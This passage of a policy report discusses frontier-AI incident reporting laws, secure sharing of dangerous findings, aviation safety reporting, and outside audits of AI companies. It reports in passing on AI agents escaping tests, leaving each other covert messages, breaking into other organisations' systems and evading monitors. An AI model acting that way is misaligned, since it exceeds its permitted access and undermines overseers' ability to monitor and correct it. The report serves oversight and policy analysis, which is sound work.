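SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The federal government could therefore use a contract to stop a company from telling California about an incident. California can also accept a report made under federal rules or a federal guidance document, if these are at least as strict as its own rules. The reporting mandate that the White House announced after Anthropic's disclosures in October might eventually qualify,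 depending on its terms. New York has a similar provision but still requires a copy of each report.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release. Those that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day, a much heavier penalty than any in the state laws. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he wants a federal AI safety institute with the power to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the OpenAI incident.

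California may act sooner. In September 2026, *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cited AI agents that had worked together to defeat companies' security measures. The order led to recommendations, published on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Under these, the state would set baseline safety standards, widen incident reporting, and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

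These proposals are not law. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has also asked for a stronger SB 53.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

The main argument for a legal duty to report is that it reaches companies that would rather stay silent. Arnold and Llerena argue that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose information attract more scrutiny than those that reveal nothing. A duty removes part of that disadvantage. It can also produce comparable information, since every company has to answer the same questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence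 for later policy. But a law that excludes nearly every incident will produce little evidence, and the report also calls on California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Critics can argue that companies often write compulsory reports defensively. A report under SB 53 must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A lawyer could meet these requirements in a paragraph without explaining how the agents escaped or whether staff had missed earlier warnings. Regulators can ask follow-up questions if the law allows it. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have investigative powers, and New York's office can already make rules requiring more information after an incident.

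Reporting also takes up staff time, possibly while the same people are trying to stop an attack. Sending a short notice first and a full report later would reduce this problem. Charnock and colleagues expect regular reports on internal use to cost the most in the first round and relatively little after that, because developers already produce much of the material. They did not estimate the costs.

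The risk that reporting laws will make companies less candid is harder to answer. Both states can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, though neither fines a company for having an incident. An honest incident report might prove such a failure, and New York's office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, who can sue. Engineers who now speak frankly with a safety institute might start checking with their lawyers first. Companies might also test less, for the reasons set out earlier. Minimum testing standards would help prevent that, and a safe harbour would help with both problems.

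Some companies may also worry that a broader definition would send officials too many trivial reports. Anthropic's search of its own records suggests that this depends on the wording. The search flagged 9.2 million transcripts but found only four serious break-ins. A duty to report every unexpected internet connection could be unworkable. But if the law required a report only when a model entered another organisation's systems without permission, Anthropic would have filed four, and nobody would have needed to prove deception or catastrophic risk.

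## How can dangerous findings be shared without leaks or punishment?

Companies and governments can share dangerous findings if they pass on only what the recipient needs to fix the problem, and if the people who report it know they will not suffer for it. Otherwise, they keep quiet for fear that a report will spread the danger, because a description of how to get past a model's filter also shows others how to do it. They also fear that someone will use the report against the person or company that made it, for example in a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation. These fears need separate remedies, because classifying a report to keep it from criminals does not stop an agency from punishing its author, and promising the author immunity does not prevent a leak.

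### The nuclear filter

Anthropic and NNSA built their filter for questions about nuclear weapons by combining their knowledge without exchanging their secrets. The testing behind it began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed this was a first for a frontier model, Axios reported. The agency's specialists could draw on classified knowledge when they questioned the model there. They later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs and some example prompts.

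Anthropic used the examples to generate test conversations (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran them through the filter and sent the scores to NNSA. NNSA checked whether the filter had labelled each conversation correctly, Anthropic adjusted the filter, and they repeated the process.

In preliminary tests, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all conversations correctly. All the errors were misses, so about 73% of the test conversations must have been harmful. If there were about 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations could still raise no false alarms in a sample of 80.

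Even a low false-alarm rate matters in real use, where harmful conversations are rare. Suppose customers have a million conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 of them are harmful. The filter would catch about 95 of those. But if it also flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flagged conversation in 100 would be harmful.

When Anthropic began using the filter on a share of real conversations, the filter wrongly flagged some that were only about events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The filter also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running.

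Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has called Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the filter is pointless. But a weapons programme also needs a great deal of unclassified engineering, which a model might help collect and explain. NNSA is in a position to know how much Claude could add, but it has not published its results, so outsiders cannot settle the argument.

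Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a blueprint for building similar filters with NNSA. It is unclear whether any did. The Forum's February 2026 progress report mentions new resources on cyber and biological risks but no nuclear filter.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

NNSA could write a version of its knowledge that was safe to share. Doing the same for a weakness in widely used cryptography is much harder, because an attacker who learns even the name of the weak algorithm knows where to look.

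On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings, though this would achieve little if a customer could ask a model to find the same weaknesses again. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks.

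Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public. With an ordinary software flaw, the finder usually gives the software's maker weeks or months to write a patch, then publishes the details. But these weaknesses are in the mathematics, so there is nothing to patch. Everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them. Officials could not organise that in secret, so they had to tell a very large number of people to act without saying what was wrong.

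On 2 December, three US agencies announced in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind meant to withstand quantum computers.

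It was unclear whether the warning concerned a paper Anthropic had published two days earlier, which described a theoretical attack on the newer methods. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was separate, new and valid, and that it affected algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The companies identified themselves two days later.

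Whitehouse's confirmation is useful because his agency had not made the discovery and had no product to promote. However, it is not publicly known whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves or relied on American work.

The secrecy caused problems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the experts who could explain the threat were silent, apparently because they had promised to be, and that rumours were spreading instead. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, which officials had briefed, advised people to assume that both of the main encryption methods on today's web were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, tried to work out the weak algorithm from the methods the NSA wanted removed, and an attacker could do the same. Soghoian feared a rushed upgrade that would cost more than a planned one and might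 take important systems offline.

Investors were also guessing, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared. It describes the statements of 5 December as an effort to avoid more confusion.

The case for withholding the methods is still strong, but it gets weaker with time, because others may find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others could too. Suppose a hostile group has a 3% chance of finding the weaknesses in any month, a figure invented for illustration. Over seven months, roughly the time in which the two companies plan to finish replacing their own cryptography, the chance is 19%. Over four years, about how long Britain allows for its highest-priority systems, it is 77%.

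Telling the US government first also meant telling the NSA, which both breaks and protects codes. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses and had kept quiet to use them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. He adds that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal the security flaws it finds favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics. The NSA did push for a replacement here, which would eventually make the weaknesses useless to its own codebreakers.

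### How pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has dealt with the fear of punishment for 50 years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the collection of reports. The FAA still pays for the system, which is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It works as follows:

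1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends NASA a description of what went wrong. The form has a detachable strip with the reporter's name and contact details.
2. At least two analysts with aviation experience read the report. If it describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. The analysts may telephone the reporter to ask for details.
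4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and posts it back. The reporter now has proof of having reported, and NASA no longer has the name.
5. Staff remove the names of people and companies from the report, and delete or blur dates, times and anything else that could identify someone.
6. The report goes into a public database, where airlines and researchers can look for patterns.

Reporting a mistake to NASA can protect a pilot from a penalty, but not from a finding of violation. Suppose a pilot climbs to the wrong altitude by mistake and the FAA learns of it from radar records. The FAA may still rule that the pilot broke the regulations, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. Another FAA rule bars the agency from using the report itself as evidence.

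A pilot does not get this protection if they broke the rules deliberately, if they were unqualified to fly, or if the FAA has found that they broke the rules in the past five years. The system also does not cover crimes or accidents. If the pilot in the example had hit another aircraft, NASA would have passed the report to the FAA and accident investigators with the pilot's name still attached.

In aviation, the European Union combines protection for people who report with a duty to report. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain others must report events on a published list within 72 hours. The list includes many events that hurt nobody. Their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. If the employer identifies a safety risk, it must send its preliminary analysis within 30 days and should normally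 finish the analysis within three months. Staff can also report events not on the list.

National authorities must not record individuals' names in their databases of these reports. They must not take action over an unintentional breach they know about only because someone reported it, and employers must not penalise staff for reporting. This protection does not apply if a person did wrong on purpose or seriously disregarded an obvious risk. National criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor may bring a case.

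### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Anonymous reporting hides a pilot's identity better than it would hide an AI company's. The United States has more than 800,000 pilots, so a report about a wrong turn at a busy airport could have come from any of thousands of people. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so if an anonymous report described agents that had left each other messages and broken into a platform for AI models, anyone who followed the news in 2026 would know it was about OpenAI.

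*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what a report should contain when someone has compromised an AI agent. The list includes the agent's tools, its permissions, the contents of its memory and the messages it exchanged. An investigator needs these details to reconstruct what happened step by step, so removing more of them would make the report less useful. But they can also reveal which company built the system and how it works. The experts warned that reports might leak and that attackers might target the reporting system.

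Aviation reports can be public partly because details such as a confusing runway sign don't help an attacker, whereas an AI report may contain a working method of attack. As a possible compromise, a body without enforcement powers could keep the full report and publish only the lesson. For example, the advice "Check that test machines are really offline" would not have identified anyone, and it could have helped Anthropic in January 2026, when one of its models first broke out of a test.

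AI also has no agreed definition of an accident. In aviation, an international convention defines one as an event, between the first person boarding and the last leaving, in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major damage or goes missing. Pustozerova and colleagues found that AI definitions differ on how close an event must come to causing harm. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that caused harm, while others include near misses.

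Under the American aviation rules, this definition decides who is protected, because a pilot loses immunity if the event was an accident. An AI engineer would not know whether an event counted as an accident or a near miss. For instance, the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police never reached a detective, but it did enter a real police system. A law that gave immunity for near misses would have to settle such cases in advance, or cautious lawyers would assume that immunity did not apply and advise against reporting.

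The FAA's promise also works because pilots could otherwise lose their licences. AI engineers don't need a licence, so the state would fine their employer, and the engineers' own risk is losing their jobs. A safe harbour for AI would therefore need to limit both what regulators can do to the company and what the company can do to its staff.

### What the law already protects

American and European law offer separate protections, most of which legislators wrote for other industries. No single law both keeps shared findings confidential and protects those who share them from punishment.

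| Law | What it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 4 | Confidential business information that a company gives a federal agency | An agency's own conclusions, unless they reveal what the company supplied |
| US Trade Secrets Act | Trade secrets in federal hands; an official who leaks one faces up to a year in prison | Leaks by state or foreign officials |
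| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Companies that share signs of cyber-attacks or ways to stop them | Biological, chemical and nuclear hazards |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 | People who confidentially give an official or a lawyer a trade secret in order to report suspected lawbreaking | Reports of dangers that break no law |
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Other staff, though general employment law may protect them |
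| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of the AI Act | Reports of dangers that break no EU law |

The exemption from public-records law matters most to companies that send findings to a federal agency voluntarily. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, asked Congress in June 2026 to clarify when an agency might have to publish such information (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). In the dispute over the White House's testing framework, the government withheld all 30 records it found, which suggests that agencies will strongly resist disclosing this information. But a judge may make the final decision, so a company deciding whether to share its findings cannot be sure they will stay confidential.

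The 2015 cybersecurity law gives the broadest protection. A company that follows its rules is safe from lawsuits for sharing information, may exchange that information with competitors, and can give it to the government without losing trade-secret protection. Regulators may not use the shared information to punish lawful activity. The law covers methods of defeating a security control, so it might cover a trick for getting past a model's filter. It would not cover the discovery that a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, because that is not a threat to a computer system.

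This law is also temporary. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November, but only until 30 January 2026. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, and anything shared after that date is protected only if the law is renewed again. Information that companies shared while the law was in force stays protected, but a company can hardly build a permanent reporting channel on a law that Congress renews for a few months at a time.

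Whistleblower laws address cases where an employee knows something that the company will not report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended whistleblower protections, along with safe harbours for outside evaluators, three months before California passed SB 53. That law requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously within the company. Developers must send the employee monthly updates and tell their directors about the reports at least every three months. Covered employees can also report to the attorney general or a federal authority.

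But employees have this protection only if they have good reason to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An OpenAI employee who saw agents leaving each other strange notes in May 2026 would have found it hard to argue at the time that the notes threatened mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. European law has a similar gap, because a worrying observation may not be a breach of the AI Act. The EU's aviation rule is broader, since it protects people who report things that merely might be dangerous.

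### Competition law

Competition law affects what companies can tell each other. It forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict trade, and in the United States a firm that loses a competition case may have to pay the victims three times their losses. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of such a case may deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if that fear has little legal basis.

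The antitrust risk depends on what companies exchange. If two developers tell each other about a trick that defeats both their filters, each can fix its own product, and they still compete on price and quality. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Exchanging prices, release dates or plans for new products is much riskier. An agreement to pause development when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability is also much riskier, because a court could treat it as a deal to restrict output.

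Many safety findings fall between these cases. Rivals who see a warning that a new model can write working attacks on banks also learn how good the model is and perhaps that a release is near. A government institute acting as a go-between could pass on the warning without the commercial details.

The authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Earlier that year, Anthropic had asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead proposes new guidance, or legislation modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research. Any exemption would need limits, since large developers could otherwise use safety as an excuse to agree on slower releases or to shut out smaller firms.

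### What the companies tell each other

The main channel between rival AI companies is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. In May 2026 the Forum listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its home page has since listed only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but those are the Forum's founders, so Amazon and Meta may still be members.

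Members share three kinds of information, as set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

- weaknesses in models, such as tricks for bypassing safeguards;
- threats from people who try to steal or tamper with models;
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

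A member that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing its own models or improving its filters. This rule is meant to reassure companies that rivals will not use their warnings to build better products. It is probably hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns how another company's model found a software flaw cannot forget it when working on the next commercial release.

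Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged information about security vulnerabilities and collections of methods for bypassing safeguards, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements at member firms. It has not described a specific fix or said how many warnings members have sent, so outsiders cannot verify this claim.

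Governments do not automatically receive this information. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with them, and it planned to bring in other AI companies first. Officials hear from individual companies instead. Meserole told Congress that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including through CAISI, and urged lawmakers to strengthen these before creating new ones. An agency that hears from one company may therefore not learn that others have seen the same problem. Developers outside the Forum, such as xAI, may not hear about the problem either.

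The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from legal reporting. It warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to a reporting duty, and it argues that voluntary channels suit most near misses better because very broad duties would give officials too many trivial reports. Its members would benefit, since they could choose which near misses to report to governments. The EU's aviation rule is a counterexample, because it requires people to report many near misses and protects those who do. The rule also addresses the Forum's concern that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, by asking for a brief notice within days and allowing months for the analysis.

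## What can outside auditors add?

An outside auditor can read a company's confidential records, question its staff and publish a judgement on its safety claims. The government and the public then learn whether the claims are sound without seeing the records. METR did this in October 2026, when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found the company's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House, but the accord does not specify what the auditors may see or who will read their reports.

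### How an audit works

A safety institute mostly tests what a model can do, while an auditor also checks whether the company does what it has promised. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both the verification and the evaluation depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

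Suppose a company claims that its staff investigate every alert from its monitoring system within a day. An auditor could check this from the company's logs, but not by questioning the model. If 30 of 200 randomly chosen alerts waited longer, the auditor could publish that the claim is false and that about 15% of alerts wait too long. The auditor wouldn't have to describe any of the alerts, and so wouldn't risk showing attackers how to avoid setting them off.

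Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and management's minutes and documents. For the most sensitive material, the company could admit only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI model summarise documents that are too secret to show, but if it used its own model, the auditor would be relying on the product under audit.

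The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions.

The paper also recommends auditing the whole company, not just its products, because a model can do harm without going on sale. An unreleased OpenAI model did harm at Hugging Face six months after the paper came out.

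### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing goals the company did not intend) was low. METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

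The reason the risk is low matters as much as the conclusion. Good safeguards might also work on the next model, but a model that is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe becomes less safe with every gain in capability. Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 by the time METR published its judgement of July's risk.

METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since misbehaviour that a monitor missed may show others how to get past it. But METR could correct the favourable impression that the public version gave of the monitoring without publishing the examples, which someone who had read only that version could not have done.

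METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, which makes its favourable conclusion less reassuring. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a company's models are highly dangerous, and that a reviewer never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer would detect a high risk 80% of the time, a favourable review should lower the outsiders' estimate to about 2%. If the reviewer would detect it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 8%. METR did not estimate how often its methods would detect a high risk. Its doubts do not weaken its criticism of the monitoring, which rests on examples it saw.

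### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system, if the company's information is accurate | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
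| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company, including its internal processes | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions than at AAL-2 | Conclusions about the company that deserve more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The fewest untested assumptions | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

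The events at OpenAI show how AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits differ. An AAL-1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model involved, could have missed the research model. An AAL-2 audit in June 2026 might have included interviews with the team that in May had seen agents leaving each other messages. The auditor would still have had to talk to the right people and understand why the messages were important, which OpenAI's own managers did not understand.

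AAL-4 deals with a different problem, a company that lies. Even an auditor who could rule out lying might miss a hazard that the company had not noticed either. Most of the failures in the summer of 2026 happened because companies did not read their own records, so regular AAL-2 audits would probably have helped more than waiting for the science that AAL-4 requires.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture from time to time, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for whatever changes daily.

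### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its terms, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out almost in full, give each company four layers of control:

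1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
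4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

If the board committee heard directly from an auditor, it would be less likely to miss warnings than the leaders of OpenAI's July response were.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law "over time", and promised to carry them out either way.

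The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The table lists the dates they agreed on, as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the main remaining questions.

| Deadline | Commitment | Still open |
|---|---|---|
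| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How independent the team must be of the people who build the models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and when the audit must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | What counts as the minimum |
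| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Whether anyone outside the company learns the result |

The deadlines are awkward because companies must hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to apply. The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September it was to assess whether a company's controls worked, but in December the White House said it was "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Monitoring a model's safety would require continuous access, whereas an auditor could assess the controls in one visit.

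The auditor reports to the board committee. The accord's published terms do not require the company to send the report to the government or publish any of it. A company could therefore keep every promise in the accord without telling officials anything new about its models.

### Who pays and who chooses

Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out that the accord names no auditors. Each company will therefore presumably choose and pay its own, which gives the auditor a reason to go easy on the client. The strength of this incentive depends on a few quantities, which the following invented figures illustrate.

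Suppose an auditor discovers that a client's monitoring does not work. An honest report would make the client 40 percentage points more likely to hire someone else. The client is worth $5 million in future profits, so honesty costs the auditor an average of 0.4 × $5 million = $2 million. A soft report has a 10% chance of later exposure, which would cost the auditor $10 million in penalties and lost business, or $1 million on average. The auditor is therefore $1 million better off, on average, writing a soft report.

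If an inspector rechecked enough audits to raise the chance of exposure to 25%, a soft report would cost the auditor $2.5 million on average, and the auditor would do better financially by being honest. The same would be true if an independent body assigned auditors and paid them from a common fund, because clients could no longer punish a harsh report by switching auditors. The pressure to write soft reports may be worse in AI than in accounting, because an auditor who loses one of the handful of frontier developers has few other clients to turn to.

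*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three other economists, describes a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that supports such reforms. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Findings about misalignment would be harder to recheck, however, because there is no standard instrument for measuring it as there is for chimney emissions.

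Brundage and colleagues leave open who should pay for audits, but they call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. In the meantime, they would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting their new jobs.

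Financial auditing went through a similar argument. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and earned even more from consulting for it. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted such consulting and in 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that inspects auditors and can bar them from the work. Brundage and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI, with the government giving final approval to its standards. Like financial auditing, the accord has internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it carries no legal duty and nobody inspects the auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) also asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so it might gain if the rules shut out less qualified competitors.

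### Finding enough auditors

The companies gave themselves four weeks, from 3 to 31 December, to hire auditors, though AI auditing barely exists as a profession. A good audit team needs experts in testing AI models, safety, computer security and corporate governance. Few organisations have them all, so Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or joint teams, and an accreditation system with different grades and specialities.

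Outside audits may not require very many people. Suppose six companies each released a major model every three months, and each audit took ten people eight weeks, the time METR first agreed to spend on Anthropic's incidents. The work would occupy about 40 full-time auditors. But the companies want to hire the same people and can usually pay them more. Strict waiting periods for former employees would make the shortage worse, since someone who has just left OpenAI may know best where to look in its records but is also the least independent auditor.

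Brundage and colleagues worry that if auditing grows too fast, it could become a "checkbox exercise", in which auditors confirm that a company has the right documents without finding out whether its safeguards work. They therefore want auditors to set their own tests and measures rather than just confirm that a company passed the ones it chose.

### After a bad finding

If an auditor found that a company's monitors miss half of its models' attempts to break out of a test, the auditor would, under the accord, tell the board committee, which would have to make sure the company fixed the problem. The company would have no deadline and could release its next model before fixing it. If the auditor's contract forbade disclosure, the auditor could resign but might not be free to explain why. The accord gives no outsider a way to check whether companies fix the problems that auditors find.

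An unfavourable audit could have consequences even if no regulator acted, as long as buyers or insurers relied on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health care and defence, and settle insurers' pending questions about which AI risks their policies may exclude. A company with an unfavourable audit might then lose a contract or pay more for insurance.

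Such consequences also give a company a reason to keep the auditor away from anything embarrassing, much as the drawbacks of disclosure can discourage testing. To reduce that risk, Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, limited so that victims of real harm can still be compensated. A minimum scope for every audit would also help, because the company could not leave out its internal models.

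### Private auditors or a state inspector?

A government inspector would solve several of these problems. The company could not choose or dismiss the inspector, and the government would receive the findings automatically. Inspectors with security clearances could also use classified knowledge of weapons, as NNSA did with Claude.

Supporters of private auditors reply that governments may lack the technical skill, staff and speed, and the EU's evaluation unit is small. Brundage and colleagues argue that using a range of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, would avoid relying entirely on the state or letting companies assess themselves. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have both experience of the problem and a stake in the answer.

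The reported halt to CAISI's publications suggests that government evaluators are vulnerable to political pressure, which is another argument for private auditors. An administration would find it harder to silence several private firms, though it could still pressure the companies that hire them.

A mixed system could keep most of the advantages of private and public auditing. Private auditors would read the companies' records, a public body would assign and inspect the auditors, and government specialists would handle tests that need classified knowledge. To narrow the gap between what companies know and what the government knows, auditors would also need a duty to report serious hazards to the government and legal protection when they did, neither of which the September accord provides.

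## Do companies act on what outside testers find?

AI companies have publicly documented a specific fix for about one in seven of the significant risks that outside testers have reported in frontier models. They have probably fixed more in private, but outsiders cannot tell how many. The main evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues that Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026.

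### How the study counted responses

Casper and colleagues examined 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers selected the adverse test results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard. They used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, so companies could not easily object to the standard. They then applied preset criteria for significant risk.

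| Findings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | – |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% of adverse findings |
| Significant risks with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 | 14% of significant risks |
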